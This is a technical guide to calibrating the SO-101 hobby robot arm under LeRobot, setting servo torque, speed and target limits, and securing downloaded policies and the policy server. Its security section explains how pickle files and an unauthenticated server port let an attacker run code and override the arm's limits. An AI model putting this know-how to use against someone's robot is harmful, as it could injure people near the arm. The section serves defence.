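3. Move each joint slowly through its full range while the software records the limits. Under LeRobot 0.6.0 this leaves out the wrist roll, which automatically gets the full range of the sensor, as Arm's *Calibrate the leader and follower* explains.
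4. Repeat both steps on the other arm, then compare the recorded ranges with the table below.
5. Load the saved file with the motors switched off and check that all six joints report sensible positions. This is Espejel's test, and it catches a wrong port or a dead motor before anything moves.
6. Place both arms in similar poses, clear the workspace and move the leader one joint at a time. Stop if the follower does anything unexpected.

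NVIDIA's guide says to move each joint to its mechanical stop, while Arm's advises stopping just short of it. This matters because LeRobot takes the midpoint of the recorded range as the joint's zero. If an owner stops 10° early on one side only, perhaps because a cable is in the way, the zero shifts by 5°. Touching both stops gently avoids this shift.

NVIDIA supplies a script that compares a follower's ranges with a small set of earlier calibrations. Espejel lists its averages and the band of two standard deviations that counts as a pass:

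| Joint | Average range, steps | Passing band |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 2725 | 2661–2789 |
| Shoulder lift | 2350 | 2196–2504 |
| Elbow | 2222 | 2204–2240 |
| Wrist bend | 2329 | 2295–2363 |
| Wrist roll | 4026 | 3798–4254 |
| Gripper | 1475 | 1409–1541 |

A result slightly outside the band may only reflect a different print. The leader's handle moves less than the gripper, so its range doesn't belong in the last row. Under version 0.6.0, the check can't detect a wrong zero at the wrist roll, because every arm gets the same range there and the zero depends on how well the owner centred the wrist by eye.

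### Calibration faults

The easiest fault to recognise is encoder wrap-around. The sensor's count jumps from 4095 to 0 at one point in the turn, and if a joint crosses that point during calibration, the software records a range of nearly a full turn. Espejel's leader arm showed a shoulder range of 4054 steps, which fell to 2356 after he or she centred the joint properly and repeated the sweep. Any joint other than the wrist roll with a range near 4000 steps needs recalibrating before the arm moves.

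In spring 2026, some SO-101 owners found that the wrist zeros of their leader and follower arms no longer matched, so the follower's wrist jumped when they started controlling it. *fix*, a proposed change to LeRobot (cwzhong627-source, 2026), attributes the problem to the software giving the wrist a fixed range whose midpoint could differ from the pose the owner had set. In the proposal's example, the difference is about 20 steps, or less than 2°, which seems too small to explain a visible jump.

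Two days later, the LeRobot developer Maximellerbach (2026) described a more serious cause in *docs(feetech): documenting root cause of wrist calibration issues*. Calibrating several times in a row could push the sum of the stored offset and the current position outside the sensor's range, which made the servo return impossible readings. Unplugging both the power and the USB cable cleared the fault. According to *±180° wraparound census* (2026), version 0.6.0 corrected the wrist calibration, so owners of older installations should update and recalibrate.

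The census also checked 878 community datasets for traces of wrap-around. Jumps of more than 300° between consecutive frames appeared in 23 of them, affecting 81 of 42,872 episodes. About half of the affected episodes came from one dataset. A policy trained on the whole collection would probably learn little from so few bad examples, but replaying a bad episode on a real arm can send the wrist almost all the way round at full speed, swinging whatever the gripper holds.

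Loading the wrong arm's calibration file can be hard to notice because the leader and follower arms have the same joint names, so software can accept one arm's file for the other. VideoSDK's *Nothing moves*, a troubleshooting page for remotely controlled arms, warns that the numbers then look plausible while the arm moves wrongly. LeRobot may prompt the user to choose whether to use an existing calibration file, and NVIDIA advises users who are unsure to cancel and check the arm's name.

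Old recordings have a larger position error because LeRobot has changed how it defines each joint's zero. Zero was once the joint's position with the arm stretched out horizontally, and is now the middle of the joint's range. Hugging Face's *Backward compatibility* converts old data by shifting the zero of the elbow and the shoulder lift by 90° and reversing the shoulder lift's direction. Without this conversion, a command could put an outstretched gripper about half a metre from its intended place. Policies trained on old recordings need the same conversion, although some newer checkpoints have a calibration correction built in.

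### A shared action space for different arms

Two people who build an SO-101 will rarely fit the servos at exactly the same angles, so the same raw motor position can produce different poses on their arms. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-REPLICA*, a benchmark that other laboratories can rebuild for about $1,050, solve this by training policies on a common scale. For joint $i$, they convert the raw position $a_i$ into a shared value $u_i$:

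$$u_i = 180\,\frac{a_i - a_i^{\text{offset}}}{r_i}, \qquad r_i = \frac{a_i^{\max} - a_i^{\min}}{2}.$$

The offset is the joint's raw position when the arm stands in a standard L shape, and $a_i^{\min}$ and $a_i^{\max}$ are its recorded limits. To run a policy on another arm, the software reverses the formula with that arm's own calibration:

$$a_i = a_i^{\text{offset}} + \frac{r_i\,u_i}{180}.$$

Huang and colleagues call $u_i$ an angle in degrees, but the printed formula gives actual degrees only for a joint that turns a full circle. For a shoulder with a range of 2350 steps, it converts one actual degree to about 1.7 degrees. This does no harm as long as every arm has the same physical limits and its owner records them correctly. If a follower's shoulder had Espejel's faulty range of 4054 instead of 2356, every shoulder movement would be 1.7 times too large. LeRobot's scale of −100 to 100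 has the same weakness because it also depends on the recorded range.

To test whether the method works, someone with no experience of the benchmark built a second copy at another location. Huang and colleagues ran four policies there for 360 attempts in total. Average success on the ten standard tasks was 22% for ACT (21% at the original site), 28% for SmolVLA (29%), 32% for π0, the predecessor of π0.5 (32%), and 54% for π0.5 (53%). Results on individual tasks varied more, but each had only five attempts at the new site.

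The match is encouraging, but it supports the whole recipe rather than the formula alone, because the second site also copied the lighting, cameras and object positions. In a smaller test that isolated calibration, Huang and colleagues added random errors with a standard deviation of 5° to the calibration values. π0.5 then missed its targets and completed none of the three tasks. They didn't repeat this test enough to report a success rate.

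### Measured repeatability

Repeatability is how closely an arm returns to the same point, even if that point is the wrong one. A wrong zero therefore doesn't affect it. The standard method, ISO 9283, sends the arm to a set of points many times and measures the distance $d$ of each arrival from the average position. The result is the mean distance plus three standard deviations:

$$R = \bar d + 3\sigma_d .$$

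Kim and colleagues moved ARMADA to five points 30 times and tracked its gripper with 12 cameras. Its position error averaged 2.63 mm, versus about 0.1 mm for the collaborative industrial arms they compared it with.

Other cheap or flexible arms vary widely. *PyRobot* (2019) reports tests of the LoCoBot arm. *Strong, Accurate, and Low-Cost Robot Manipulator* (Chebly, Little and colleagues, 2025) presents a printed arm called Forte. *Application of the ISO 9283 standard to test repeatability* covers Baxter, a commercial two-armed robot.

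| Arm | How the testers measured it | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|
| LoCoBot | motion capture, 10 visits per pose, no load | 0.33–0.58 mm |
| Forte | the designers' own tests | 0.47 mm |
| ARMADA | motion capture, 30 visits per point | 2.63 mm |
| Baxter | infrared motion capture | 2.9 and 3.3 mm |

Nobody appears to have published a repeatability measurement for the SO-101, so an owner who needs one has to make it. Forte and ARMADA are not good substitutes because they drive their joints differently. Forte's parts cost less than $215, but its large joints use cables and belts, which have little play. ARMADA's motors have 10:1 gears and yield easily when pushed, while the SO-101 has 345:1 gears with noticeable backlash.

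### A bench test with a pointer and paper

A pen and graph paper are accurate enough to find errors of several millimetres. The *WAM Accuracy and Repeatability Study* by the robot maker Barrett used a similar set-up, with a pen on the arm and paper taped to the floor. The step of approaching from both sides comes from *An 8-mm diameter Fiber Robot Positioner for Massive Spectroscopy Surveys* (2014), which tested small geared motors for telescopes.

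1. Clamp the arm to the table, tape down the graph paper and fix a felt-tip pen in the gripper.
2. Write a short script that sends the arm to one fixed pose about 35 cm from the shoulder, where the pen barely touches the paper. A firm touch would hide some of the play.
3. Approach the pose 15 times from the left. Change the pen's colour and approach it 15 times from the right.
4. Find the centre of each group of dots. The distance between the two centres is the sideways backlash, and the formula for $R$ gives the repeatability within each group.
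5. Raise the pose a few centimetres and measure the pen's height beside an upright ruler. Compare it with the height calculated from the joint goals to find the vertical error, which includes sag and any wrong zero.
6. Repeat the test with the heaviest object the arm will carry, and again after an hour of use.

### Clearance from objects and people

The owner can use rough values for these errors until they have measured them. The table adds these values as if all the errors acted in the same direction.

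| Source | Assumption | Error at 35 cm |
|---|---|---|
| Backlash | 1° in each of three joints | 12 mm |
| Wrong zero | 2° at the shoulder | 12 mm |
| Sag | the median hand error in *AMBIT* | 11 mm |
| Repeatability | ARMADA's average | 3 mm |
| Total | | 38 mm |

It is therefore reasonable to keep fragile objects at least 5 cm from the arm's intended path. A long tool needs more room. If it adds 15 cm to the arm's reach, the error from backlash alone grows from 12 mm to about 20 mm.

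That distance isn't enough for people, because a wrapped joint, a wrong file or a bad policy can send the gripper anywhere it can reach. The SO-101's 42 cm reach, a 15 cm tool and the 5 cm margin add up to 62 cm. Seeed Studio's *Getting Started with SO-ARM100 and SO-ARM101 Robotic Arms in LeRobot* advises at least one metre, which leaves 38 cm for someone leaning forward. The distance should be measured to the nearest part of the body, usually a hand or the face, so the leader arm also needs to be outside the follower's reach.

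### When imprecision is dangerous

Most position errors make the task fail without harming anyone. If the gripper closes 6 mm to the side of a foam cube, the cube stays on the table. A policy trained on the same arm may have learned to compensate for the arm's sag. Recalibrating can change the zero positions that the policy learned with, which is one reason to keep the calibration file with the checkpoint.

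The same 6 mm error matters more when the arm works close to a surface. If a wrong zero places the goal below the tabletop, the servos keep pushing towards it and can trap a finger that would otherwise have had room. Errors of a few millimetres also matter when the gripper holds a blade, or when it pours a liquid that could miss the cup.

An uncalibrated SO-101 is poorly suited to taking objects from a person's hand. The person's fingers are often only 1 or 2 cm from where the gripper aims, and the arm's position error can be about twice that. The person can instead put the object on the table and step back before the arm picks it up.

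## Setting force, speed and range limits below the policy

A policy's output contains no limit on force, so the owner has to set limits in the power supply, the servos and the program that drives the servos. Limits closer to the motor generally keep working through more kinds of failure. A low supply voltage still limits the motor if all the software is wrong, but a cap in a Python program has no effect when the owner runs a different program.

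The servo's permanent memory (EPROM in the manuals) keeps its settings without power, while its working memory (SRAM) returns to its starting values after a power cut. If the control program crashes, neither memory changes, so the servo keeps these limits while it drives towards its last goal. The table combines the register map in AIFITLAB's *FEETECH STS Servo* with LeRobot's settings for the SO-101.

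| Limit | What it bounds | Where it is stored | After a power cycle | LeRobot's setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply voltage | stall torque and top speed | power supply | unchanged | none |
| Maximum torque | push of each joint | permanent memory | kept | 50% on the gripper, factory 100% elsewhere |
| Live torque limit | the same, with immediate effect | working memory | reset to the maximum torque | none |
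| Overload protection | how long a hard push lasts | permanent memory | kept | 25% threshold on the gripper, factory 80% elsewhere |
| Temperature limit | heat in the motor | permanent memory | kept | factory 70 °C |
| Joint range | goal positions | permanent memory | kept | recorded at calibration |
| Acceleration | how quickly a joint speeds up | working memory | reset | 254, the highest value |
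| Speed | top speed of a joint | working memory | reset | none |
| Relative target limit | gap between goal and present position | control program | set again at each start | none |

LeRobot overwrites some settings in permanent memory whenever it configures the arm. According to the SO-101 driver guide on Mintlify, these include the gripper's torque and overload settings and every joint's control gains. If an owner lowers the gripper's maximum torque to 30%, LeRobot will reset it to 50% at the next connection. LeRobot doesn't write a torque limit for the other five joints, so they keep the owner's values.

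Any program that can use the serial port can also rewrite these settings. The settings on the ROBOTIS Dynamixel servos in Koch-type arms are slightly harder to change by accident, because these servos accept writes to permanent memory only while torque is off.

### Supply voltage

A servo's stall torque and top speed both rise with voltage. ServoDatabase's *Feetech STS3215* lists the 7.4-volt servo at about 19.5 kg·cm and 0.19 seconds per 60° at 7.4 V, and at 16.5 kg·cm and 0.24 seconds at 6 V. Seeed Studio supplies its standard kit with 5 V adapters for both arms. Extending this trend to 5 V gives about 14 kg·cm, less than half the torque of the 12-volt follower in the Pro kit, so a buyer who only wants to move foam cubes can limit the force by choosing the standard kit.

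The owner of a 12-volt arm can use an adjustable power supply instead. brnikita lists an operating range of 4 to 14 V for the 12-volt servo. At 9 V, the servo should have roughly three quarters of its usual torque and speed. Chris Albertson, who replied to Pratkanis in *Feetech STS3215 Gears Stripped*, greatly reduces the voltage while developing software and raises it once the code works. He also puts fuses in the power lines.

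The factory settings may not protect a servo from too much voltage. Docs.rs' *st3215 0.0.2*, a software package for these servos, gives the factory value of the protection register as 44, which turns on protection against heat, excess current and overload, but not the wrong voltage. Going by these values, a 7.4-volt servo on a 12-volt supply would flash its warning light and keep running.

### Torque limit

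The servo stores its torque limit twice, in tenths of a percent of stall torque. Changes to register 48, the live limit, take effect immediately but last only until the next power-up, when the servo replaces them with the permanent value in register 16. A change to register 16 has no effect until that power-up. The register map therefore implies that a new gripper keeps its full strength during its first LeRobot session unless the software also writes register 48.

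After a power cut, the servo keeps a new permanent value only if the lock flag in register 55 was 0 when the value was written. AIFITLAB and Docs.rs disagree about the flag's initial value, so the owner should set the flag to 0, write the limit, set the flag back to 1, switch the arm off and on, and read register 48 to check that the limit was saved.

The torque limit can't be very low, because the arm has to lift itself. By the earlier estimate, the outstretched SO-101's weight is equivalent to a load of about 2.5 N at 35 cm from the shoulder, so the shoulder needs around 30% of its stall torque to hold the arm level. A limit of 50% leaves enough torque to hold an object of about 170 g at that distance.

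The percentage is only approximate because the servo has no torque sensor. The load it reports is the share of the supply voltage it applies to the motor. If the torque limit caps that share, as seems likely, it also lowers the joint's top speed.

### Overload, current and temperature protection

Overload protection limits how long a hard push can last. At the factory settings, a servo that exceeds 80% of its maximum torque for two seconds drops to 20%. Feetech's *Product Specification STS3215* (2020) gives the same 80% threshold. In brnikita's test, the protection triggered at 20 kg·cm, about two thirds of the rated torque, so it may trigger at a somewhat lower load than the nominal threshold.

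Lowering the torque limit can accidentally disable this protection. If an owner limits a joint to 50%, its load never reaches the 80% threshold, so the timer never starts. The joint can then press at half strength indefinitely. At the factory settings, it would press at full strength for two seconds and then drop to a fifth of that. Anyone who lowers the torque limit should lower the overload threshold too.

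LeRobot does both on the gripper to prevent motor burnout. Mintlify describes 25 as the torque that remains after an overload, but in both register maps it is the threshold that starts the timer. The remaining torque is a separate setting with a factory value of 20%. If the register maps are right, the 12-volt gripper can squeeze with about 18 N at the tip of the jaw for two seconds and then drops to about 7 N. If a heavy object slips out shortly after a firm grasp, this drop may be the cause.

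Overload protection works less well at the shoulder. The remaining 20% of torque is less than the 30% needed to hold up an outstretched arm, so the arm can sink onto whatever stopped it.

The servo's current protection probably never triggers at its factory setting, because the threshold is about 3.25 A and Servo Database lists a stall current of at most 2.7 A. LeRobot lowers the gripper's threshold to about 1.6 A, but this is probably still too high, since a gripper at half torque should draw only about 1.35 A.

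An owner shouldn't rely on the temperature limit even to protect the motor, since brnikita's servo overheated without triggering it.

### Joint range

Calibration writes each joint's lowest and highest positions to the servo's permanent memory, according to Mintlify's page on Feetech motors. These limits still hold if the policy or the control program fails. The exception is the wrist roll, which LeRobot gives the sensor's full range, so a bad command can twist the cables.

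An owner might want to narrow a joint's range, for example to keep the arm away from one side of the table. LeRobot places a joint's zero at the middle of its range, so trimming only one end moves the zero and makes every command wrong. With LeRobot's default degree units, trimming both ends equally avoids this. The owner can instead clamp the goals in the control program, which protects less well but doesn't change the calibration.

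Even when each joint is within its limits, the joints' combined positions can put the gripper below the tabletop. Chiche and colleagues handled this in software by rejecting any target less than 5 cm above the robot's base plane. UniLabSim's *Hardware Safety Layers* recommends a sequence of checks between a policy and the motors: rejecting missing or infinite values, clamping each joint to its range, clamping the size of each step, and then limiting the rate of change.

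### Acceleration and speed

LeRobot sets the acceleration to 254, or about 2,200° per second squared, which lets the 12-volt servo reach its top speed of about 273° per second in an eighth of a second. Chiche and colleagues used 50 for the arm joints. The difference matters most in short movements, where the joint has to start braking before it reaches full speed. A single 30° move peaks at about 260° per second with a setting of 254 and about 115° per second with a setting of 50.

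A servo can overheat if its acceleration setting is very low. In brnikita's continuous swinging test, a servo set to 2 overheated, while one set to 5 stabilised at about 60 °C.

The speed register directly limits how fast a joint turns, and so how hard the arm can hit someone. LeRobot's configuration for the SO-101 has no field for it. Chiche and colleagues set it to 1500 for the arm joints and give the unit as turns per minute, which can't be right because the servo's top speed is about 46 turns per minute. In the register's usual unit, steps per second, 1500 is about 132° a second, roughly half the top speed.

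The unit of the speed limit depends on another servo setting, and the alternative unit is 50 times larger, so an owner should time a 90° turn after setting a speed to check it. The limit is stored in working memory. A servo that restarts during a dip in supply voltage therefore also loses its speed limit, possibly without any warning from the control program.

### The relative target limit

The relative target limit, `max_relative_target` in LeRobot, caps how far each commanded position can be from the joint's present position. The original code is in D-Robotics' *Add safety limits on relative action target*, a copy of the change that added the limit to LeRobot. For every command, the driver reads the present position and subtracts it from the requested goal. If the difference exceeds the cap, the driver shortens it and logs a warning. It then sends the present position plus the resulting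 difference.

Hugging Face leaves this limit unset for the SO-101, Koch, LeKiwi, OpenArm, reBot B601, Reachy 2, the OMX arm and the arm of the Hope Jr humanoid. It was also unset in August 2026. The current driver reference lists 0.6.1 as the latest stable version. The Unitree G1's configuration has no field for the limit. LeKiwi's limit applies to its arm but not its wheels. The owner has to set it on the robot's own computer because the laptop's configuration lacks the field.

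At $f$ commands per second, a cap of $\Delta$ degrees allows a joint speed of at most

$$\omega_{\max} = f\,\Delta .$$

The speeds in brackets are for a point 35 cm from the joint.

| Cap | 30 commands a second | 60 commands a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1° | 30°/s (0.18 m/s) | 60°/s (0.37 m/s) |
| 2° | 60°/s (0.37 m/s) | 120°/s (0.73 m/s) |
| 5° | 150°/s (0.92 m/s) | 300°/s (above the servo's top speed) |
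| 10° | 300°/s (above the servo's top speed) | 600°/s (above the servo's top speed) |

The real speed is usually lower, since a joint rarely covers the whole gap before the next command arrives. But a 10° cap doesn't limit the 12-volt servo's speed, and a 5° cap doesn't either at 60 commands a second. A March 2026 user log on GitHub shows an SO-101 running at 60 commands a second with the cap unset.

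The individual safety limits in Mintlify's example range from 10° for the shoulder lift to 30° for the wrist roll. At 30 commands a second, none of these limits slows an arm joint down. But with a cap as small as 1°, the arm would barely move, because the servo in brnikita's tests did not move for commands of fewer than 10 steps, or 0.9°.

The cap is only sometimes in degrees. The gripper uses a scale from 0 to 100, on which 5 units are about 6.5° for a typical calibration. Koch arms use a scale from −100 to 100 by default, so the same cap corresponds to a different angle at each joint.

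### How the cap limits a push

The cap also limits how hard the arm presses on something that blocks it, because the push grows with the gap between the goal and the actual position. Combining the torque limit with the control law in BAM, a software library that models servo motors, gives the torque of a stalled joint as

$$\frac{\tau}{\tau_{\text{stall}}} \approx \min\left(L,\; g\,K_P\,\Delta\right),$$

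where $L$ is the torque limit as a fraction, $K_P$ is the position gain, $g$ is a constant of the servo and $\Delta$ is the cap in radians. With a 5° cap, the goal stays within 5° of the point where a trapped hand stopped the joint, however far beyond it the policy aims. The push can't build up over time either, because LeRobot sets the controller's integral gain, which would add up the error, to zero.

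Hello Robot's *Handling Dynamixel servo overload errors* describes the same principle in the company's Stretch robot. When the gripper stalls, the software moves the commanded position back slightly, which reduces the motor current. One of the company's command-line tools doesn't start this protection. A script that writes directly to the servos also bypasses LeRobot's cap.

The size of the effect on an SO-101 is uncertain because nobody seems to have published $g$ for its servo. Two rough estimates are possible:

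- GitHub's *update param* proposes a BAM model for the related STS3250 servo. It borrows $g$ from a different make of servo and carries a note that the value needs debugging. With it, a joint at LeRobot's gain of 16 reaches full drive at a gap of about 23°, so a 5° cap allows 22% of the full push.
- brnikita hung 1.5 kg on a 10 cm lever at 45° and measured an error of 1.8° to 2.6°. That load is about a third of the stall torque. If the test used the factory gain of 32, a joint at LeRobot's gain would need 10° to 15° for its full push, and a 5° cap would allow a third to a half of it.

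The outstretched arm needs 30% at the shoulder to hold itself up, so under a 5° cap it would sink if the lower estimate is right and hold if the higher one is. An owner could find out which is right by using a luggage scale to measure the pull of a blocked joint at several gaps.

### What tighter limits cost

Trossen Robotics' *Teleoperation* has new users of its larger arms start with a cap of 5 and warns that the cap may make the follower move less smoothly. It also shows how to remove the cap once the user feels confident. A policy may not be able to adapt to a lagging follower as a person can.

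A speed limit can cause errors when a policy learned from fast demonstrations. The policy's action chunk closes the gripper at a fixed point in the sequence, so if the limit makes the arm late, the gripper closes before it reaches the cube and may knock it away. The arm can also cut corners, because it heads for the latest goal without reaching the earlier ones, and it may hit an object that the demonstrator steered around.

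It is best to set the limits before recording training data and keep them when the policy runs. The driver returns the clamped command it sent, so a recording program can store that instead of the original request. For an existing policy, sending 15 commands a second instead of 30 slows the whole movement and keeps the arm and gripper synchronized, but the policy's observations then show slower motion than its training data did.

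Robots can still do useful work under moderate limits. Chiche and colleagues' system for copying human hand movements put a foam cube in a box in 86.7% of attempts when it ran with lower gains, acceleration and speed.

A torque limit low enough to protect the gears may be too low for the arm to move. In August 2026, Pratkanis reported that the gears in a 12-volt SO-101 stripped when a joint stalled at more than 15% of maximum torque. Pratkanis had lost three servos. With the limit at 15%, the arm couldn't move, which fits the estimate that it needs 30% to hold itself up. This is one person's experience, and brnikita pressed the same type of servo to its full stall torque without reporting stripped gears. A faulty batch or hard impacts could explain the difference. Another reply suggested cushioning the mechanism and checking whether the software could make the motor start more gradually,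 which a lower acceleration setting would do on an SO-101.

### A starting configuration

These values suit a 12-volt SO-101 that moves foam cubes and receives 30 commands a second. They come from the calculations above and Chiche and colleagues' settings, but nobody appears to have tested them together.

| Setting | Register | Arm joints | Gripper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum torque | 16 | 500 (shoulder lift 600) | 500 |
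| Overload threshold | 36 | 40 (shoulder lift 50) | 25 |
| Acceleration | 41 | 50 | 100 |
| Speed | 46 | 450 | 1500 |
| Relative target limit | – | 5° | 10 units |

A speed of 450 steps per second is about 40° per second, which moves a point 35 cm from the shoulder at 0.24 m/s. If the shoulder, elbow and wrist all swing the same way, that point can reach about 0.47 m/s. Because the speed register already limits speed, the 5° cap mainly limits how hard the arm can push.

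1. Rest the arm on the table and write the torque and overload settings to permanent memory. Switch the power off and on, then read them back.
2. Start the control program with the relative target limit set for each joint.
3. Write the acceleration and speed after every connection, because LeRobot resets the acceleration to 254 and a power cycle clears the speed. It is easiest to put this in one driver that every script uses, which is how Albertson stopped burning out servos.
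4. Time a 90° turn of the base. It should take a little over two seconds. If it takes less than half a second, the speed limit isn't working.

### Checking the limits with a luggage scale

A luggage scale measures pull, so it can test a joint without anyone putting a hand near it. The base is the best joint to start with because it doesn't have to lift the arm.

1. Clamp the arm to the table and fold it until the gripper is 20 cm from the base's vertical axis. Tie a cord that doesn't stretch around the gripper, hook the scale to it and anchor the other end so that the cord pulls sideways.
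2. Turn off the relative target limit. Rotate the base until the cord is tight, then send goals 2°, 5°, 10°, 15° and 20° beyond the joint's present reading. Note the highest pull within one second and release the tension after each try.
3. Plot the pull against the gap. The slope shows how much push each degree adds, and the level where the line flattens is the torque limit. At 50% it should be about 0.75 kg, and at full torque about 1.5 kg.
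4. Set the cap to 5° and send a goal 20° away. The scale should show about the same pull as it did for the 5° gap. If it shows the maximum, the program isn't applying the cap.
5. Turn the cap off again and hold the hardest push for five seconds. The reading should drop after about two seconds, when the overload protection acts.
6. Switch the power off and on, reconnect through LeRobot and repeat the hardest push. If the reading has doubled, the servo didn't save its torque limit.

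The same method works on the gripper if the owner hooks the scale to the tip of the moving jaw and clamps the arm still. The pull should start near 1.9 kg and fall to about 0.75 kg.

The shoulder needs one more test, with all the limits on. The arm should lift the heaviest object for the task to full stretch over an empty table and hold it there for ten seconds. If the arm sinks straight away, the owner can raise the shoulder's cap one degree at a time, using the slope from step 3 to work out how much force each degree adds. If the arm sinks only after about two seconds, the overload threshold is probably too low.

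## Checking a downloaded policy and the server that runs it

A limit in the driver or the servos protects people only while nobody else controls the computer connected to the arm. Downloading a policy can give someone else that control, because some model files run code as they load. Even a policy that doesn't harm the computer can move the arm dangerously, either because its makers trained it on a different set-up or because someone deliberately trained it to misbehave. An owner has to check for each of these problems separately, since a malware scan won't detect, for example, that a policy was trained with the two cameras the other way round.

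### Model files that run code

A checkpoint consists mostly of weights, and the file format determines whether they are safe to load. Many older models use pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding them, and these instructions can call any Python function, including one that runs commands on the computer. The code runs during loading, so inspecting the loaded objects afterwards is too late to prevent harm. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* explains that a malicious pickle file posing as a model can give an attacker full control of a user's computer.

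Hugging Face created the safetensors format to remove this risk. A safetensors file contains arrays of numbers and a header with each array's name, type and shape, and nothing in the format can call a function. The format is now one of the most widely used for open models, according to the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project*. LeRobot saves a policy's weights as `model.safetensors`. If a policy's weights come only as a `.pkl`, `.pt`, `.pth`, `.ckpt` or `.bin` file, they are probably pickled, and choosing another policy is easier than inspecting the file.

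A repository with safe weights can still contain harmful code. Some models need their makers' own Python code, which Hugging Face's libraries normally don't run unless the user sets an option such as `trust_remote_code`. That safeguard sometimes fails. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) describes three flaws in diffusers, a Hugging Face library for image-generating models, that let a malicious repository run code on any machine that loaded it. *Hugging Face Vulnerability Allows Remote Code Execution* (Underhill, 2026) had reported another flaw with the same result nearly two months earlier. Neither report is about LeRobot, but LeRobot uses several of Hugging Face's other libraries, so an owner should update those too.

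Plugins are an easier route into the computer. Hugging Face explains on LeRobot's download page that LeRobot automatically imports any installed package whose name starts with `lerobot_robot_`, `lerobot_teleoperator_` or `lerobot_camera_`. Developers can also ship policies and simulated environments as plugins. If a policy's page asks the owner to install a plugin, the plugin's code will run with all of the owner's permissions, even if the policy's weights are in a safe format. PyPI, the site that distributes these packages, warns that it is "not a service for auditing them".

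The hub scans uploaded files for known malware and lists the functions that a pickle file would call. This catches crude attacks but doesn't establish that a program is safe to use. For example, the hub shows the label "Safe" beside `policy_server.py` in fracapuano's *remoteserver*, a project with a copy of LeRobot's policy server. The label means that the scanner found nothing suspicious in the file, but the server could still handle data from strangers unsafely.

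### The flaw in LeRobot's policy server

Large policies often need a second computer. MolmoAct2 needs about 12 GB of graphics memory and π0 about 14 GB, while SmolVLA needs only about 2 GB. Many owners therefore run the policy server on a desktop or a rented machine and connect the robot client to it over a network. Trossen Robotics' *Async Inference* recommends this arrangement for slow VLAs on the company's own arms.

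That connection had a serious flaw. The policy server unpickled any data sent to its network port without requiring a password, so anyone who could reach the port could run commands on the server. The robot client unpickled the server's replies, so a hostile server could take over the robot's computer in the same way. The connection was also unencrypted. VulnCheck's *LeRobot Unsafe Deserialization Remote Code Execution via gRPC* (2026) lists the flaw as CVE-2026-25874, its number in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and rates it 9.3 out of 10. The record covers every version up to 0.5.1.

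The server checked the type of each object it received only after unpickling it. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-25874* also points out that comments beside the pickle calls made an automated security checker ignore them. The developers had apparently seen the warning and switched it off.

The score of 9.3 describes the danger to the computer. VulnCheck left the field for human safety undefined and rated the effect on other connected systems as none, so the score would be the same if the server had no robot attached. In April 2026, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added that a working demonstration of the attack existed and that attackers could automate it. CISA recorded no real attacks in its assessment.

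### Whether a fix exists

No vulnerability database names a fixed version. A researcher using the name chenpinji reported the flaw in December 2025, and LeRobot's developers acknowledged it in January. According to The Hacker News, they said this part of the code was experimental and needed an almost complete rewrite. Steven Palma, the project's technical lead, said LeRobot had been "primarily a research and prototyping tool", so the security of deployed robots had not been a strong focus. Valentin Lobstein of VulnCheck found the flaw independently and published more details in April. It was still unpatched then, and the developers planned to fix it in version 0.6.0.

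Version 0.6.0 came out on 7 July 2026, and Hugging Face's release post doesn't mention the flaw. Nine days later, OSV's *CVE-2026-25874* (2026) still listed no fixed version, and Endor Labs' *LeRobot Unsafe Deserialization Remote Code Execution via gRPC* lists no patch either. VulnCheck lists versions "through 0.5.1" as affected, but it last updated its record on 23 June, two weeks before 0.6.0 came out, so the range doesn't show whether later versions are safe. The newest release, 0.7.0, dates from 5 November.

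SecureLayer7 describes the proposed repair, pull request 3048, which replaces pickle with safetensors for arrays and JSON, a plain text format, for everything else. An owner can check for it in a few minutes:

1. Find the folder where Python installed LeRobot and open `async_inference` inside it.
2. Search `policy_server.py` and `robot_client.py` for `pickle.loads`. If it appears in either file, that program still has the flaw.
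3. Look for a file called `safe_serialization.py`, which the repair adds. The developers may have fixed the flaw differently, so its absence proves nothing if the pickle calls have gone.
4. Search the neighbouring `transport` folder as well, because the server uses helper functions from there.

According to SecureLayer7, this repair replaces the data format but adds neither a password nor encryption, so the connection would still be open to strangers. The network settings below are therefore worth keeping after an update.

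Owners who still need NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5 have a reason to stay on an old version of LeRobot. Version 0.6.0 replaced N1.5 with N1.7, and Hugging Face tells these owners to install 0.5.1, which has the server flaw and lacks the wrist calibration fix that came with 0.6.0. It is reasonable to use 0.5.1 to run an old checkpoint on a single computer, but not to run a policy server that other machines can reach.

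### From the server to the arm

Hugging Face's *Asynchronous Robot Inference* describes a client that carries out the action chunks a server sends. The client has no independent way to tell a good chunk from a bad one, so someone who controls the server can send the arm any sequence of joint positions at any time. They can also see the images from the arm's cameras.

If the attacker controls only the server, the limits on the robot's side still apply. The driver shortens large jumps if the owner has set a relative target limit, and the servos stay within their torque and speed settings. But the attacker can then use the pickle flaw to run code on the robot's computer. That code can bypass the driver by writing directly to the serial bus, then raise the torque limit and clear the speed limit. Of the limits covered so far, only the supply voltage would be certain to remain. By the earlier estimate,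 an SO-101 at full speed can hit a face with about three times the permitted force.

The server starts without a policy, and the client specifies which one to load when it connects (Hugging Face's *Asynchronous Inference*). With no password, a second client on the same network could probably make the server load a different policy while the arm is running. An attacker could do this without breaking into the server, and it could also happen by accident in a classroom where several arms share one graphics card.

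### Network settings for the policy server

The safest arrangement is to have no server. The `lerobot-rollout` command in the July release post takes no server address, so a policy that fits on the robot's own computer doesn't need a server. The command also offers real-time chunking for slow policies, which reduces the pauses that lead people to use a server.

Hugging Face's examples start the server on the address 127.0.0.1, which accepts connections only from the same computer. Other users of a shared machine can still connect. The server usually becomes exposed to the rest of the network when the owner changes the address to 0.0.0.0 so that a second computer can connect. Resecurity's *CVE-2026-25874* confirmed the attack on version 0.4.3 with a server started on 0.0.0.0.

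An encrypted SSH tunnel connects two computers without opening the port:

1. Start the policy server on the graphics computer with `--host=127.0.0.1 --port=8080`.
2. On the robot's computer, run `ssh -N -L 8080:127.0.0.1:8080 user@graphics-computer`, with the real user name and address. SSH checks the login and encrypts the traffic.
3. Start the robot client with `--server_address=127.0.0.1:8080`. The tunnel carries the connection to the other machine.
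4. Block port 8080 in the graphics computer's firewall. On a rented machine, close every incoming port except the one for SSH.
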